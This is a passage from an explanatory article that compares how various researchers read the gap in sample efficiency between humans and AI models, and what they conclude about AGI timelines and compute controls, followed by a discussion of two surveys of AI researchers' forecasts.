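Patel's bet that demand for human software engineers will rise by 2028 suggests that he doesn't expect this route to succeed by then. But a company's human researchers, given much better tools, might solve sample efficiency without a self-sustaining loop.

### Who concludes what

People who agree about most of these facts draw very different conclusions from the data gap. Patel thinks the gap shows a fundamental difference between people and models, but that companies can build extremely useful systems without closing it. One reader objected that the field should build on what models do well and stop worrying about what people do better. Patel replied that if models are already this useful without human-like learning, models that also had it would be far more powerful and more frightening.

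Byrnes concludes that much better learning algorithms exist, because the brain uses one. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI if someone found the right algorithm. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. If he is right, controlling the supply of AI chips would do little to stop someone who knew the algorithm.

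Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that current methods lack something fundamental. Because nobody knows how to supply it, she infers that AGI isn't close. Knoche at first presented Bouchard's conclusion as nearly the opposite of Byrnes's, but Byrnes objected that the two are compatible. An important algorithm can be missing today and take one year or thirty to find, so the data gap may show that something is missing but not how long it will take to find.

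Knoche attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, the small size of networks compared with brains, and techniques that developers have not yet applied to language models. He expects further savings in data to require more computing. He thinks training an AGI would take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best consumer graphics card can provide, so controls on large computing centres would still matter. He allows that the finished system might run on much smaller hardware.

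LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence by getting larger, because text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He thinks that even every document ever written would not contain what a child learns by pushing a cup off a table. He wants systems to learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, mainly from video, and to plan with those predictions. He therefore disagrees with the coverage argument partly about the kind of data needed.

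A commenter on Knoche's post thought AGI would probably arrive as models grow from about ten trillion parameters to a thousand trillion, with reinforcement learning making up for inefficient learning. The commenter also expected this AGI to be "hobbled" and slow to learn deep skills unless someone found a better method. Whether such a system would count as AGI depends on the definition.

### What researchers expect

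A survey suggests that scepticism about scaling was common among AI researchers in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the results that March in its panel's report on the future of AI research. Most of the 475 people surveyed were academics, and 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

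The question behind this result was about a method, although the result is often cited as if three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was far away. Someone could expect AGI within ten years and still answer "very unlikely" because they think it will take a new idea. It is also unclear what respondents counted as "current approaches". Some may have meant only larger pretraining runs, while others may have included reinforcement learning and systems that plan and take notes. They also answered before models could handle the games in ARC-AGI-3.

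An earlier and larger survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that the answers depended heavily on wording. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as including rare and awkward cases that a list of tasks leaves out.
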